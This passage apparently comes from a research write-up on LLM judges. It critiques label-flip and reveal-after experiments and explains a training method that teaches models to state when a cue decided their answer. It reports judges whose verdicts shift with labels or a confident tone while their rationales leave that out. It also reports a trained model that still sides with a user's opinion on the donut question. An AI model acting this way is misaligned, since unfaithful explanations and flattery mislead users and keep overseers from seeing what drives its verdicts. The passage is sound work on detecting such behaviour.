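If the judges were following labels, flipping them should have sent verdicts to summary 2. Instead, verdicts moved to summary 1 both times. The last column is half the difference between the two label conditions, and it is zero for three of the five judges. (Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time, so a weak preference for a label could be hidden there.)

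Most of the movement therefore looks like a preference for summary 1 that appears once any labels are present. It is less clearly a preference for the first position. The prompt lists summary 1 first, but the researchers write that they randomized the order and do not explain how the numbering followed it. The label swap may also have been faulty, since a judge at temperature 0 would produce identical counts, as Qwen did, if the labels had never changed.

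The ratio also exaggerates small movements. Under true labels with the evidence-first protocol, only 13 of Qwen's 1,000 verdicts moved, but it scored 0.77 because 10 of those 13 moved toward the label.

The reveal-after condition has a similar problem. With the direct protocol, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed after the judge saw the true labels, compared with 5% to 22% with the evidence-first protocol. But Mistral chose summary 1 in every pair, whether the labels were flipped or true, so the labels alone don't explain why it revised 76% of its verdicts. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its verdict was wrong. A control that shows the same labels a second time would measure how many verdicts change just because the judge is asked again.

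### What happened to the rationales

When the labels did not change the verdict, explanation drift averaged between 0.75 and 0.81 for each of the five judges, which the researchers interpret as substantial rewriting. By their formula, these values correspond to cosine similarities of −0.5 to −0.62, meaning that the embeddings of the two explanations pointed in largely opposite directions. This is hard to believe for two short comments on the same summaries, and a calculation error seems more likely.

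On the other measure, where 1 means an explanation matches the favored label, Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three at most 0.10. These averages are all below 0.5, so the explanations were usually closer to the other label. Without scores for explanations written under the blind condition, the averages are weak evidence about the labels' influence.

The comparison between protocols is more believable. When the researchers padded one summary or made it sound more confident, drift was 0.08 to 0.11 with the evidence-first protocol, 0.13 to 0.18 with the direct one and 0.22 to 0.28 with the criteria protocol. The criteria protocol also moved the most verdicts towards the altered summary. Asking for structured reasoning can make a judge easier to sway, perhaps because the judge gives a confident tone higher marks for fluency.

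Even a steadier rationale may not mention a cue that influenced the judge. In the evidence-first protocol, the labels remain visible while the judge writes its notes, and the final justification may refer only to those notes. If a label made a summary seem more accurate, the judge would record the accuracy in its notes and repeat it in the justification, with no place to mention the label. Hiding the labels while the judge takes notes would solve this.

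### Training a model to name the cue

Hase and Potts pursue the other aim directly. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, teaches a model to state in its reasoning whether a cue decided its answer:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
2. A second model uses the cued reasoning and answer to predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its own reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts until the prediction comes out right.
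4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The whole process repeats for up to six rounds.

For GPT-OSS-120B on questions of logical entailment, the share of influenced answers that the second model could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. To compare settings, Hase and Potts combine the two rates into one score:

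√(share of influenced answers identified × (1 − false alarm rate))

A model scores 0 if it never mentions the cue or if it always attributes its answer to the cue. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though one of the prompts described the test to the model. The improvement also carried over to cues that were not in the training data.

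The trained models still follow cues. In one case, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and says they think it was not. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed that it was acceptable, without mentioning the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before.

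Hase and Potts trained models to answer questions about general knowledge, logic, ethics and law. Neither they nor the studies of judges discussed here trained LLM judges. The method hardly worked for cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment that marks an option as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that argue for an answer. Invented citations and emotional tone mostly push the 2026 judges away from an answer, so training judges this way might fail for the cues that affect them most.

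The other obstacle is that verdicts also change by chance. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15 verdicts in 100 when the prompt included a majority claim, but it changed about 9 in 100 when the same prompt was sent again. Training on single runs would therefore teach it to attribute many chance changes to the majority claim. Running each pair several times with and without the cue would give cleaner training data, but would take several times as much compute.

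If the training did carry over to judges, it would complement the other remedies. Developers can only warn about, delete or swap cues that someone has already thought of. A judge that mentioned unfamiliar cues in its rationales would show developers what to test next.
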